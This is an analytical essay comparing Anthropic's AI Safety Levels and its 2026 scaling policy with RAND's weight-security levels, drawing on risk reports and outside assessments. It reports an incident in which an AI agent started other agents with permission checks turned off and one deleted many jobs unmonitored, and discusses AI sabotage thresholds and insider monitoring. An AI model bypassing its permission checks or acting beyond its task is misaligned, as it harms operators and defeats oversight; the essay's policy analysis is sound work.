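In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy that had defined its ASL-3 protections. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that these protections should continue to apply across Anthropic's models. Anthropic now describes its security in periodic Risk Reports. The first is more than a hundred pages long, and about two of those pages cover model weight security.

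The second came out on 14 August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, lists the ten controls in its appendix on weight security:

- limits on outgoing bandwidth
- two-party approval for access to the weights
- allowlisting of programs
- hardware security keys
- authorisation of devices
- restrictions on where cloud storage may be
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
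- segmented networks
- central monitoring that looks for anomalies
- rules that reject privileged operations from unapproved locations

Most of these measures were already in the 2025 report. The list still gives no sign of the items that were missing then, such as independent layers or machines reserved for Anthropic. It does add that privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again after an hour. That is much longer than the 60 seconds RAND gave as an example at SL2, where it suggested frequent re-authentication for people who handle weights or security-critical code. However, Anthropic may have stricter rules for the weights themselves, and "privileged cloud accounts" may refer to a different group.

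According to the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic also attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but it redacted the caveats and didn't identify the six, so readers can't assume that any particular control works without exceptions. The scope is broadly the same as in version 2.2, and Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could currently stop the attackers outside that scope. The blog's account of the appendix doesn't give a RAND level.

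The August report includes incidents that show how exceptions can go unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the largest. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which roughly 50,000 people could use. The setting that disabled the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic later reviewed stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

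Those filters belong to the deployment half of ASL-3, so the gap doesn't show that anyone could have stolen the weights. But it began when Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect and lasted eleven months. A company that judges its own compliance with a standard can evidently be wrong about an entire route into its systems.

Another incident was closer to weight security. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of this from the deletion, because its offline monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agents. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented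 the permission bypass. ai.rud.is notes that the monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to secure, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity. This expansion makes it harder to follow RAND's advice to keep weights in a few central places. Another reason is that Anthropic restricts other ways of getting unsafeguarded access to a model, which makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

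Outside scrutiny has grown somewhat. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report since April 2026, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This lets a body other than the company's executives ask for a review, though a review of a whole Risk Report is much broader than the hands-on attacks RAND wanted.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, now also requires large AI developers to publish details of their efforts to prevent risks to public safety. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's framework covers how it evaluates and reduces those risks and how it would respond to an incident.

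When Anthropic announced the framework, it argued that it should be explicitly illegal for an AI company to lie about complying with its own framework. This would make a company's security claims more credible. Anthropic also wanted the requirements to stay flexible and lightweight so that they could adapt as best practices emerge, which leaves the company to decide how specific its claims are. A company that faces penalties for false statements has a reason to write "highly protected" instead of listing measures that an investigator could check.

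## Protection against states: the undefined ASL-4 and RAND SL4

Anthropic finished its ASL-3 standard but never finished ASL-4. In 2023 it published a sketch of ASL-4 security that was closer to RAND's SL5 than to SL4. In 2025 it reduced the sketch to a single phrase, which was closer to SL4. In February 2026 it gave up defining future ASLs and instead recommended SL4 to the industry, but it has not promised to reach SL4 itself.

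### The sketch of 2023

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) offered "an early guess" at ASL-4 and warned that its thinking would probably change a lot. It wanted theft of the weights to be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even if a significant number of employees, and the model itself, helped the thieves. Security would have to exceed that of the strongest technology companies of the day. Anthropic gave these examples of what that might take:

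- physical security to the standard of intelligence agencies, such as SCIFs, which are rooms built to keep eavesdroppers out
- software protection like that for Top Secret / Sensitive Compartmented Information, a US category for intelligence secrets, or stronger
- first-rate testers who attack the system with access to privileged internal accounts
- confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a machine works on it
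- AI models that help with the defence
- automated detection and strong internal controls

Anthropic expected sufficient measures to require new security research and several years of planning. It wanted software to check all use of the model for attempts to copy out the weights, with alarms that would trigger a shutdown. It also wanted outside audits to support its claims about these measures.

This is more than SL4, which describes a system that will likely stop most standard state operations, each with up to about 100 people and $10 million. A theft is "prohibitively costly" only if no state would think the weights worth the price. One of Anthropic's guesses was that an ASL-4 model's weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program", and a government might well spend hundreds of millions of dollars on that. That is the budget of a top-priority operation (OC5), and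 stopping one requires SL5.

The possible accomplices, a significant number of employees and the model itself, also suggest that ASL-4 is closer to SL5. RAND's experts scored a standard state operation 3 out of 5 for getting an agent hired, and a significant number of employees working together is a much greater threat than one agent. None of RAND's definitions of its five attacker classes includes help from the model being stolen. Still, Anthropic didn't promise that a determined state would fail, and RAND's cautious definition of SL5 doesn't guarantee it either.

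### "State-level adversaries"

In versions 2.1 and 2.2, which took effect in March and May 2025, Anthropic described the ASL-4 Security Standard only as protection against theft of model weights by "state-level adversaries". Anthropic removed the references to colluding employees and top-secret facilities and specified no measures in their place.

Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 security at the next weapons threshold, which covered models that could help moderately resourced states. For models that could dramatically accelerate AI research, ASL-4 was the minimum, and Anthropic expected that it might need a higher standard.

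The ASL-4 of 2025 was nearer to SL4 than to SL5, although "state-level adversaries", taken literally, includes the largest operations of the most capable states, which would make ASL-4 equivalent to SL5. SL5 is the obvious candidate for the standard above ASL-4, and if ASL-4 already matched it, it is hard to see what that higher standard would have been for. The weapons threshold also suggests something less than SL5, because the states that gain most from a model that meets it are moderately resourced, and few of them could run an OC5 operation.

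GovAI went further and equated the two, explaining in a footnote that the old policy had called SL4 the "ASL-4 security standard". That is a fair guess at Anthropic's intent, but the phrase about state-level adversaries doesn't include a RAND level or any of RAND's measures.

By then Anthropic had also dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below. Anthropic explained in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which also covers earlier versions, that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". If so, Anthropic had less reason to write an ASL-4, since a numbered level is a single package of safeguards for several capabilities that arrive together.

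### Two columns in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It replaces future ASLs with a table of four capability thresholds and two sets of safeguards for each. One set is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and the other is what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks reliably low.

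RAND SL4 appears only in the advice to the industry. Anthropic has kept the wording about weight security through version 3.4, which this summary follows:

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against "opportunistic theft" of weights |
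| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider set of uses, plus advice to policymakers | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| Being in a position to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that such sabotage won't happen, with no RAND level |
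| Automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams | Exploratory security research, central logs of critical AI development, and other projects | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", plus protection against insiders up to the chief executive |

For new weapons, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 but plans to use ASL-3, extending its existing protections to more kinds of dangerous requests. The phrase "at least as strong" allows better security, but Anthropic doesn't commit to stopping any attacker that ASL-3 doesn't cover.

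For automated research, the industry recommendation is that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic's plan describes work the company will do rather than a result it must achieve. That work includes "moonshot" research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, but Anthropic could finish all of it and still be well short of SL4.

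The thresholds have changed more than the security attached to them. In version 3.0, the threshold for new weapons covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, in May 2026, it has covered models that a well-resourced team could use instead of recruiting one of the world's few hundred or so leading specialists, and the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19. A model could meet one version of this threshold and not the other, so Anthropic can change when it recommends SL4 without changing the security it describes.

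### When Anthropic would bind itself

Anthropic calls the recommendations its "north star" but says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. In an appendix to version 3.4, it sets out three situations in which it would bind itself in some way:

1. **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations. It would delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
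2. **All the relevant competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic would then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it could judge, and delay its own work until it did.
3. **One competitor has a better safeguard.** There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at comparable or lower cost. It would then make a significant effort to match the safeguard, though not necessarily delay anything.

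"Highly capable" here covers only models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic had a model that could help design new biological weapons but couldn't greatly speed up AI research, the promises to delay would not apply, even if Anthropic were years ahead of everyone else. SL4 security for that model would remain a recommendation unless a competitor achieved it first at a cost Anthropic could match.

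There is also a large gap between the case where Anthropic is clearly ahead and the case where all its competitors are careful. If Anthropic is level with a competitor that neglects security, it hasn't promised to delay. Anthropic presumably left this gap on purpose, because it thinks pausing alone would do harm in that situation, which is also a likely one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", in which clear evidence of a long lead would be hard to find.

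Even when a promise applies, it doesn't strictly require SL4. Anthropic would have to make a strong argument or match its competitors' overall record, and it might be able to do either with security other than SL4.

### Is SL4 enough against top-tier states?

For automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers show that stolen weights would not make any users, "including those backed by top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It estimates that this would likely require roughly SL4, which looks one level too low on RAND's scale. SL4 covers the standard operations of the leading cyber powers, while SL5 covers their top-priority operations.

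A model that doubles the pace of AI progress is the sort of target a government would make a top priority. The objection that a team backed by a top-tier state isn't always running a top-priority operation is therefore not very convincing for this threshold, though it is true in general. Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and a government on the other side of that contest has the same reason to want the weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of its past goals, justifies the moonshot projects by saying that the company may one day be targeted by the world's best-resourced attackers.

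The recommendation itself contains a better defence. Anthropic would base the required security on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by "a credible industry-wide safety regime". Members of the regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If the regime bound all the top cyber powers, the remaining attackers might be no stronger than OC4, and SL4 would be about right. But in November 2026 Amodei was still urging the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety. The two countries had an incident hotline, which falls far short of a regime that would let a company stop worrying about Chinese intelligence.

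Anthropic may also have chosen SL4 because nobody can reach SL5. That would be understandable in a plan, but these are meant to be "ambitious" recommendations about what it would take to keep the risk low, which doesn't depend on what is feasible.

The estimate is also lower than what Anthropic had in mind in 2025. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated research needed at least protection against state-level adversaries, and possibly stronger protection. The recommendation no longer includes that possibility, although the risk it was meant to address has not decreased.

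The recommendation probably makes most sense if the argument about top-tier states is the requirement and SL4 is a rough estimate of the security needed to meet it. Anthropic wrote that it had built the recommendations around "analysis and arguments making a strong case for safety". A company that met SL4 but still expected a determined superpower to steal its weights would not have made that case, so SL4 is better treated as a minimum for this threshold than as a target.

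### Does "opportunistic theft" mean SL2?

The recommendation for simpler weapons has the opposite problem. Roughly the same threshold used to require ASL-3 security, but Anthropic now recommends only "precautions against opportunistic theft of model weights". RAND used "opportunistic" to describe SL2, and Anthropic used it to describe the ASL-2 Security Standard.

The rest of the recommendation is somewhat stricter. Anthropic wants a strong argument that individuals and "relatively small teams" won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. A small team can be very skilled, and RAND's OC3 category, which requires SL3 protection, includes teams of ten professionals working for a few months. Anthropic's one example of a precaution, central control over outside applications and software updates, also resembles the software tracking on RAND's SL3 list. Anthropic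 says only that the argument "will likely require" the precautions it recommends, so a developer might need more.

Since thieves can sell or publish weights, a developer who wants to show that theft wouldn't help a small terrorist cell also has to stop skilled criminal gangs, and precautions against opportunists wouldn't be enough.

On balance, the wording is closest to SL2, but the stated goal requires something nearer to SL3. The wording fits Holden Karnofsky's remark that he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups. According to GovAI, Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0.

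Anthropic's own plan commits to at least ASL-3 here, which is stronger than its advice to the industry. This is unusual, because for the thresholds with SL4 the advice is much stronger than the plan. SL4 is the only RAND level Anthropic names, so its advice goes from something like SL2 straight to SL4, skipping SL3, the level people most often equate with ASL-3.

### The collective-action argument

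Anthropic's case for separating its plans from its advice goes roughly like this:

1. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do, not just one.
2. If a careful developer pauses to build safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The careful one also loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.
3. Beyond ASL-3, the necessary safeguards may be too difficult for one company to achieve alone.
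4. A company should therefore commit by itself only to what it can achieve by itself, and push for the rest across the industry.

Anthropic acknowledged that the situation in the second step had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic added that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. These results were a weak basis for asking other companies or governments to act, and US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

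Only the third step depends on RAND. Anthropic had managed ASL-3 on its own at reasonable cost, so it needed evidence that the next level was different. As an illustration, it quoted RAND's remarks that SL5 is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community".

Anthropic correctly attributed these remarks to SL5, the level RAND was describing. But they support Anthropic's argument less well than they seem to. The latest wording of ASL-4, the standard Anthropic was giving up, was closer to SL4, which is also the level Anthropic now recommends. SL4 may be achievable even if SL5 is impossible. A hurried reader could easily conclude that RAND had called SL4 unreachable.

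The quotation is more relevant to the stricter standard that Anthropic had thought dramatic acceleration might need, but even there it supports only part of the argument. RAND argued that a company needs help from a government's security services. Competitors can't supply that help by being more careful, though they can make it easier for a company to take the time by slowing down too.

Anthropic later offered better evidence of its own. In May 2026 it reported that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. Isolated networks have few or no outside connections, so they are an obvious way to keep a state's hackers away from the weights. If a well-funded company can't work that way in time, it may indeed be unable to promise strong security against states on its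 own.

### Reactions to the change

GovAI was at first rather negative about version 3.0 and became more positive after studying it. Its most useful observation about security is that the policy's starting point changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding requirements and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it begins with modest requirements and will raise them if competitors do better or if it has a clear lead. If nobody has good evidence about competitors, Anthropic ends up with strong security under the old policy and with ASL-3 under the new one.

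GovAI worried less than some others about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, because it had never thought a pause likely. It said Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. GovAI preferred the last option, partly because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

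The old policy created another bad incentive, which was to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could commit Anthropic to very expensive security or a pause. Separating SL4 from Anthropic's own duties removes that incentive. The drawback, in GovAI's view, is that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report won't cause the alarm that an actual pause would have.

GovAI also thought that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or funding for its own safety goals. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and GovAI feared that some would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. It argued that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

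Anthropic has since done more of that. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI without humans), and control over the pace of the frontier. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Protecting model weights isn't one of the five, though audits could include it. A law requiring something like SL4 would most directly address the problem Anthropic described.

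thezvi was harsher, writing that Anthropic had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" left about when to release a model. Anthropic promises to make a good argument and decides for itself what counts as one. The criticism is a little too strong, because Anthropic's promises for the case in which it leads are real, though narrow. But it explains why the reference to SL4 matters. SL4 is one of the few standards in the recommendations that someone outside the company wrote, and it isn't binding there.

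### Which thresholds Anthropic says it has crossed

Anthropic publishes its current goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026. It says there that its most powerful models can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore treats the threshold for simpler weapons as crossed and applies ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic had not declared that its models could help develop new kinds of weapons. The Roadmap still lists that capability as a possible advance to watch for and uses the definition from version 3.0. Anthropic already analyses the danger of sabotage in its Risk Reports, because it increasingly relies on its models to write important code. It considers the risk of catastrophic sabotage very low but not negligible.

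Anthropic's assessment has changed fastest on the threshold for automated research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross even the lower of its two old research thresholds, full automation of an entry-level researcher's work, though it found this increasingly hard to rule out. In October, it thought its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". In November, it told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold.

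The definition helps to explain how that could happen so quickly. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The alternative is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate.
- AI's own contribution to research is a plausible and substantial cause of the doubling.
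- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, so effective scale grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). That is a high bar, but Anthropic can cross the threshold before the progress happens, as it did in November, because it only has to expect such progress.

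Under version 2.2, the same finding would have required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard. Under version 3.4, it triggers Anthropic's research and monitoring plans, makes the promises about competitors apply, and requires an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have made the same declaration under the old rules, but the declaration fits GovAI's point about incentives.

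The finding also means that the recommendation of SL4 now applies to an existing model. Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to discuss whether the company is meeting the corresponding standard. Anthropic presumably isn't meeting it, since the company conceded in August that no frontier developer could stop the attackers that ASL-3 leaves out.

### How far the security work has got

Anthropic expected to have achieved most of its Roadmap goals by the time it reached automated research, but the finding came before the target dates of the two most relevant goals. The first is to harden its internal systems broadly by completing "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. The second is to have a central record of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027, which AI models would search for signs of theft, sabotage or suspicious behaviour by insiders.

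The moonshot research comes closest to addressing the threat from states. Anthropic had started two projects by April 2026. In one, it built a prototype of its main workflows under "extreme security practices", including isolated networks, to learn how much they would slow staff down. In May it postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to put more effort into the general hardening.

By October, the results were more encouraging than Anthropic's doubts in May had suggested. It had run workloads in the prototype environments, listed the controls it would need and begun to put them into production. It also planned to run some models for ordinary use in isolated environments soon.

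However, Anthropic hadn't focused on the physical security meant to go with the isolated networks. This is a serious gap compared with SL4, because much of the difference between a state and a criminal gang on RAND's scale is physical. Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its hardening goals on 19 October, as it prepared to build more of its own.

The other moonshot project protects against tampering more than theft. Anthropic built a system that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights, so that an intruder couldn't secretly swap in an altered model. Anthropic now signs all the tokens its models produce internally, which has already revealed one harmless glitch. The system wouldn't stop anyone from copying the weights, but it is useful because a state might prefer sabotage to theft.

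At the end of November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its latest model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes it as a delay to training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delayed release, meant to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

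Since version 3.1, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and the six-week delay suggests that it sometimes will. Six weeks may be enough to improve particular safeguards, but it is very little time for reaching SL4, since Anthropic estimated in 2023 that security against states would take several years of advance planning.

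## How outside analysts have translated between the scales

Outside analysts have rarely stated an Anthropic level in RAND's terms. Four organisations that compare AI companies' safety policies have examined ASL-3, and none gave it a RAND level. GovAI equated the two scales most clearly when it took Anthropic's ASL-4 Security Standard to be SL4. Two other people estimated how secure the leading AI companies were in spring 2025, and both put most of them at SL2 or between SL2 and SL3.

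### The case for matching the numbers

Someone who treats ASL-3 as SL3 and ASL-4 as SL4 can point to three similarities:

1. On both scales, the line between non-state and state attackers falls roughly between levels 3 and 4.
2. Anthropic based its first list of ASL-3 measures on a draft of RAND's report and credited two of the report's authors.
3. Many of the measures are the same.

The translations depend mostly on the first similarity. In a summary table in its policy, Anthropic described the ASL-3 standards as protection against non-state adversaries, which sounds like SL3. GovAI's equation of ASL-4 with SL4 seems to depend on the related idea that level 4 protects against states.

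Promising to stop non-state attackers isn't enough to put a company at SL3. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which collects extracts from the policies of 12 AI companies, quotes xAI as stating that its security is good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Yet Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, gave xAI 0% for its measures against theft, because it hadn't explained what they were. SL3 also requires protection against insiders, and since May 2025 ASL-3 has excluded the ones with the most access.

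The shared origin explains why the two scales looked alike in 2023, but it is weaker evidence about the 2025 version of ASL-3, for which Anthropic had replaced the list of measures and narrowed the promise about insiders. A company can also borrow from RAND without adopting its levels. Magic, which develops AI models for programming, based its planned security measures on RAND's report, but the extract METR quotes doesn't mention a specific level.

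Much of the overlap between the measures in ASL-3 and SL3 is ordinary good security. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon their highest score for measures against theft, 74%, based on almost three pages covering encryption, isolated networks, hardware security tokens and similar protections. Amazon didn't tie these to a numbered level. The overlap is most informative for unusual measures, such as limits on outgoing data. Several of RAND's most demanding measures are missing from what Anthropic has disclosed.

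Two scales that both grade only security can still use the same number for very different levels of protection. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has security levels numbered 1 to 4. At its level 2, theft of the weights should be "highly unlikely", even by a state-sponsored organisation. RAND's SL2 isn't designed to stop a criminal syndicate, let alone a state.

The software company Future AGI went further than matching the numbers, writing in a 2026 comparison of safety policies that Anthropic's policy commits it in advance to "the RAND tiers" for weight security at each ASL. This is wrong, because Anthropic has only cited RAND's report as guidance and named SL4 in its advice to the industry. Future AGI probably mistook the citation for a commitment.

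### Comparisons of policy texts

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its comparison in December 2025, using version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. It grouped the companies' own words under common headings but did not convert one scale into another. Readers can still compare the quoted wording with RAND's definitions. Microsoft, for instance, promises to protect high-risk models against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is nearly RAND's definition of SL3. Judged by wording alone, Microsoft's standard matches SL3 better than ASL-3 does.

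Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the same 12 companies that month on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, against a median of 18%. Two of the criteria are directly relevant to RAND's levels. One covers whether a company specifies in words how good its protection against theft must be for each dangerous capability, and the other covers whether it specifies this in numbers.

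Google DeepMind scored 75% and 50% on these two criteria because it uses RAND's levels. Anthropic lost marks on the first because it hadn't defined the protection needed at ASL-4. It scored 40% on a separate criterion for the security measures themselves. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic described its ASL-2 measures in detail but its ASL-3 measures only as high-level outcomes.

The 50% for numbers is rather generous, since RAND quantified the attackers but not the chance of stopping them. The only comparable figure in Anthropic's list of attackers is the estimate that about ten groups are excluded.

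These scores depend more on how clearly a company states its commitments than on how strong those commitments are. A company that promises SL2 in RAND's terms can outscore one that promises better protection in its own words. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that a company's practice may differ from its policy. So the scores show that outsiders would find it harder to judge the strength of ASL-3 than that of the levels DeepMind uses, not that ASL-3 is weaker.

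The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, drew the same contrast between DeepMind and Anthropic in its November 2025 grading sheet, *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*. It recorded that DeepMind had mapped its recommended security to RAND's levels and given reasons. For Anthropic, it repeated the company's phrase "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" and noted that ASL-4 was still undefined.

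By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was assessing a later Anthropic policy that no longer included the promise to pause. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers credited DeepMind with "sound RAND-based security-level mapping" but gave its framework a C. They gave Anthropic's framework a B- and considered it the most detailed of all. These reviewers evidently count the use of RAND's levels in a company's favour, but give it little weight.

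AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, was more willing to assign numbers. Its undated post on security plans quotes the insider wording of version 2.2, so it dates from May 2025 or later. The site summed up the companies' plans for powerful AI as "just SL3-4", which it considered very inadequate. Based on the themes OpenAI listed, it judged OpenAI's standard for "High" capability to be "SL2 or slightly better", and complained that the standard was too vague for anyone to check.

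AI Lab Watch did not assign ASL-3 a RAND security level. It quoted Anthropic on which attackers the standard covers and excludes, and called the exception for insiders "dubious". This is probably the right approach, since ASL-3 covers only part of OC3 and any single level would hide the gap.

AI Lab Watch and GovAI disagree on ASL-4. AI Lab Watch's footnote to "just SL3-4" makes an exception for Anthropic, because the company said it would eventually protect its weights against "state-level adversaries". The exception makes sense only if AI Lab Watch read that phrase literally, as covering a state's best efforts, which would require more than SL4. GovAI took the same phrase to mean SL4, and may have been influenced by Anthropic's later use of SL4 in version 3.0.

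AI Lab Watch put little weight on the promise. It pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive expected AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027, and that the company didn't seem to be on track to keep state attackers out by then. Any translation of ASL-4 into RAND's levels therefore described what Anthropic intended to do.

### A cross-check with Google DeepMind

DeepMind attaches RAND levels directly to its capability thresholds. Where one of those thresholds resembles one of Anthropic's, the RAND level DeepMind chose can be compared with the ASL Anthropic chose. The table compares them for version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

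| Capability | DeepMind's threshold and level | Anthropic's nearest threshold and level |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale": SL2 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use such weapons: ASL-3 |
| Faster AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate: SL3 | Could dramatically accelerate effective scaling: ASL-4 or higher |
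| Automated AI research | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost: SL4 | No close equivalent, but would probably also meet the threshold above: ASL-4 or higher |

The weapons thresholds are the most similar pair. If Anthropic and DeepMind agreed on how much security that danger requires, ASL-3 would be roughly SL2. By the same logic, ASL-4 would be roughly SL3 in the second row, though Anthropic's "dramatically" may be a higher bar than DeepMind's "substantially". In both rows Anthropic's number is one higher than DeepMind's. Only the third row gives the match that most people expect, and its thresholds are the least alike.

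The cross-check's weak point is its assumption that the companies agree on how much security a given danger requires. ASL-3 covers organised cybercrime and corporate espionage, and SL2 isn't meant to stop either, so the two are unlikely to be equivalent. It is much more likely that Anthropic asked for more security than DeepMind against a similar danger, in which case the cross-check mostly reflects a difference in policy.

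Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that DeepMind had aimed too low. He objected that SL2, the level DeepMind assigned to models capable of helping with mass-casualty attacks, would protect them only from "professional opportunistic efforts", and not from cybercrime syndicates or insiders. He was writing about version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework, but version 3.0 kept SL2 for its weapons threshold.

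Nevo didn't discuss ASLs in that essay, but his objection can serve as a test of ASL-3 because it concerns the two threats that SL3 adds to SL2, syndicates and insiders. ASL-3, as Anthropic wrote it in version 2.2, passes that test for syndicates but largely fails it for insiders.

Anthropic's 2026 advice to the industry is much closer to DeepMind's table than Anthropic's ASLs were. It ranges from something like SL2 for simpler weapons to roughly SL4 for automated research. The two companies' thresholds for automated research are also fairly similar now. Both depend on whether models can replace human researchers, though Anthropic's allows a higher cost and can also be met by a doubling of progress.

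Both companies also present SL4 as a task for the whole industry. DeepMind wrote that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must take it on, and Anthropic placed it among the recommendations that it doesn't promise to follow alone. The two competitors chose the same RAND level for much the same capability, which is some evidence that SL4 is a sensible choice there. It is weaker evidence that they agree on what SL4 requires in practice.

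DeepMind translates its levels into RAND's more directly than any other company, but the match is loose. It describes its levels as "goals/principles in line with the RAND framework" and expects the concrete measures to change substantially. AI Lab Watch found no details that would make the plans credible and noted that DeepMind repeatedly calls them recommendations. When DeepMind promises security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", it adopts RAND's definition of the attacker but doesn't specify how much of RAND's benchmark it will implement.

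### Estimates of actual security

A company's real security can be better or worse than its standard requires, so an estimate of that security is only indirect evidence of which RAND level the standard matches. One advantage of such estimates over the policy comparisons is that they address whether a thief would succeed.

*Security Forecast* (Romeo Dean, 2025) put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 as of December 2024, and Google possibly at level 3. The forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. It appeared in April 2025, when version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy had just taken effect and no Claude model was yet under ASL-3.

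Dean concluded that the companies' defences against insiders were too weak for level 3. He assumed that around 1,000 of their employees could interact with model weights in their daily research, and that key protections probably relied on tools such as NVIDIA's confidential computing. He based his forecasts partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, but the polls he describes covered theft by states, the difficulty of SL5 and the number of spies, not the level Anthropic had reached. His estimate of Anthropic's level therefore depends on his assumption about access.

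Dean's levels also differ slightly from RAND's. He defined level 3 as a 95% chance of defeating an OC3 attempt to steal the weights in under two months, and defined the other levels in the same way. RAND gave no percentage and allowed an OC3 operation several months and an OC4 operation a year. Dean called his levels WSL1 to WSL5, and RAND's researchers adopted the same names for the original levels in 2026, so "WSL3" now has two slightly different meanings.

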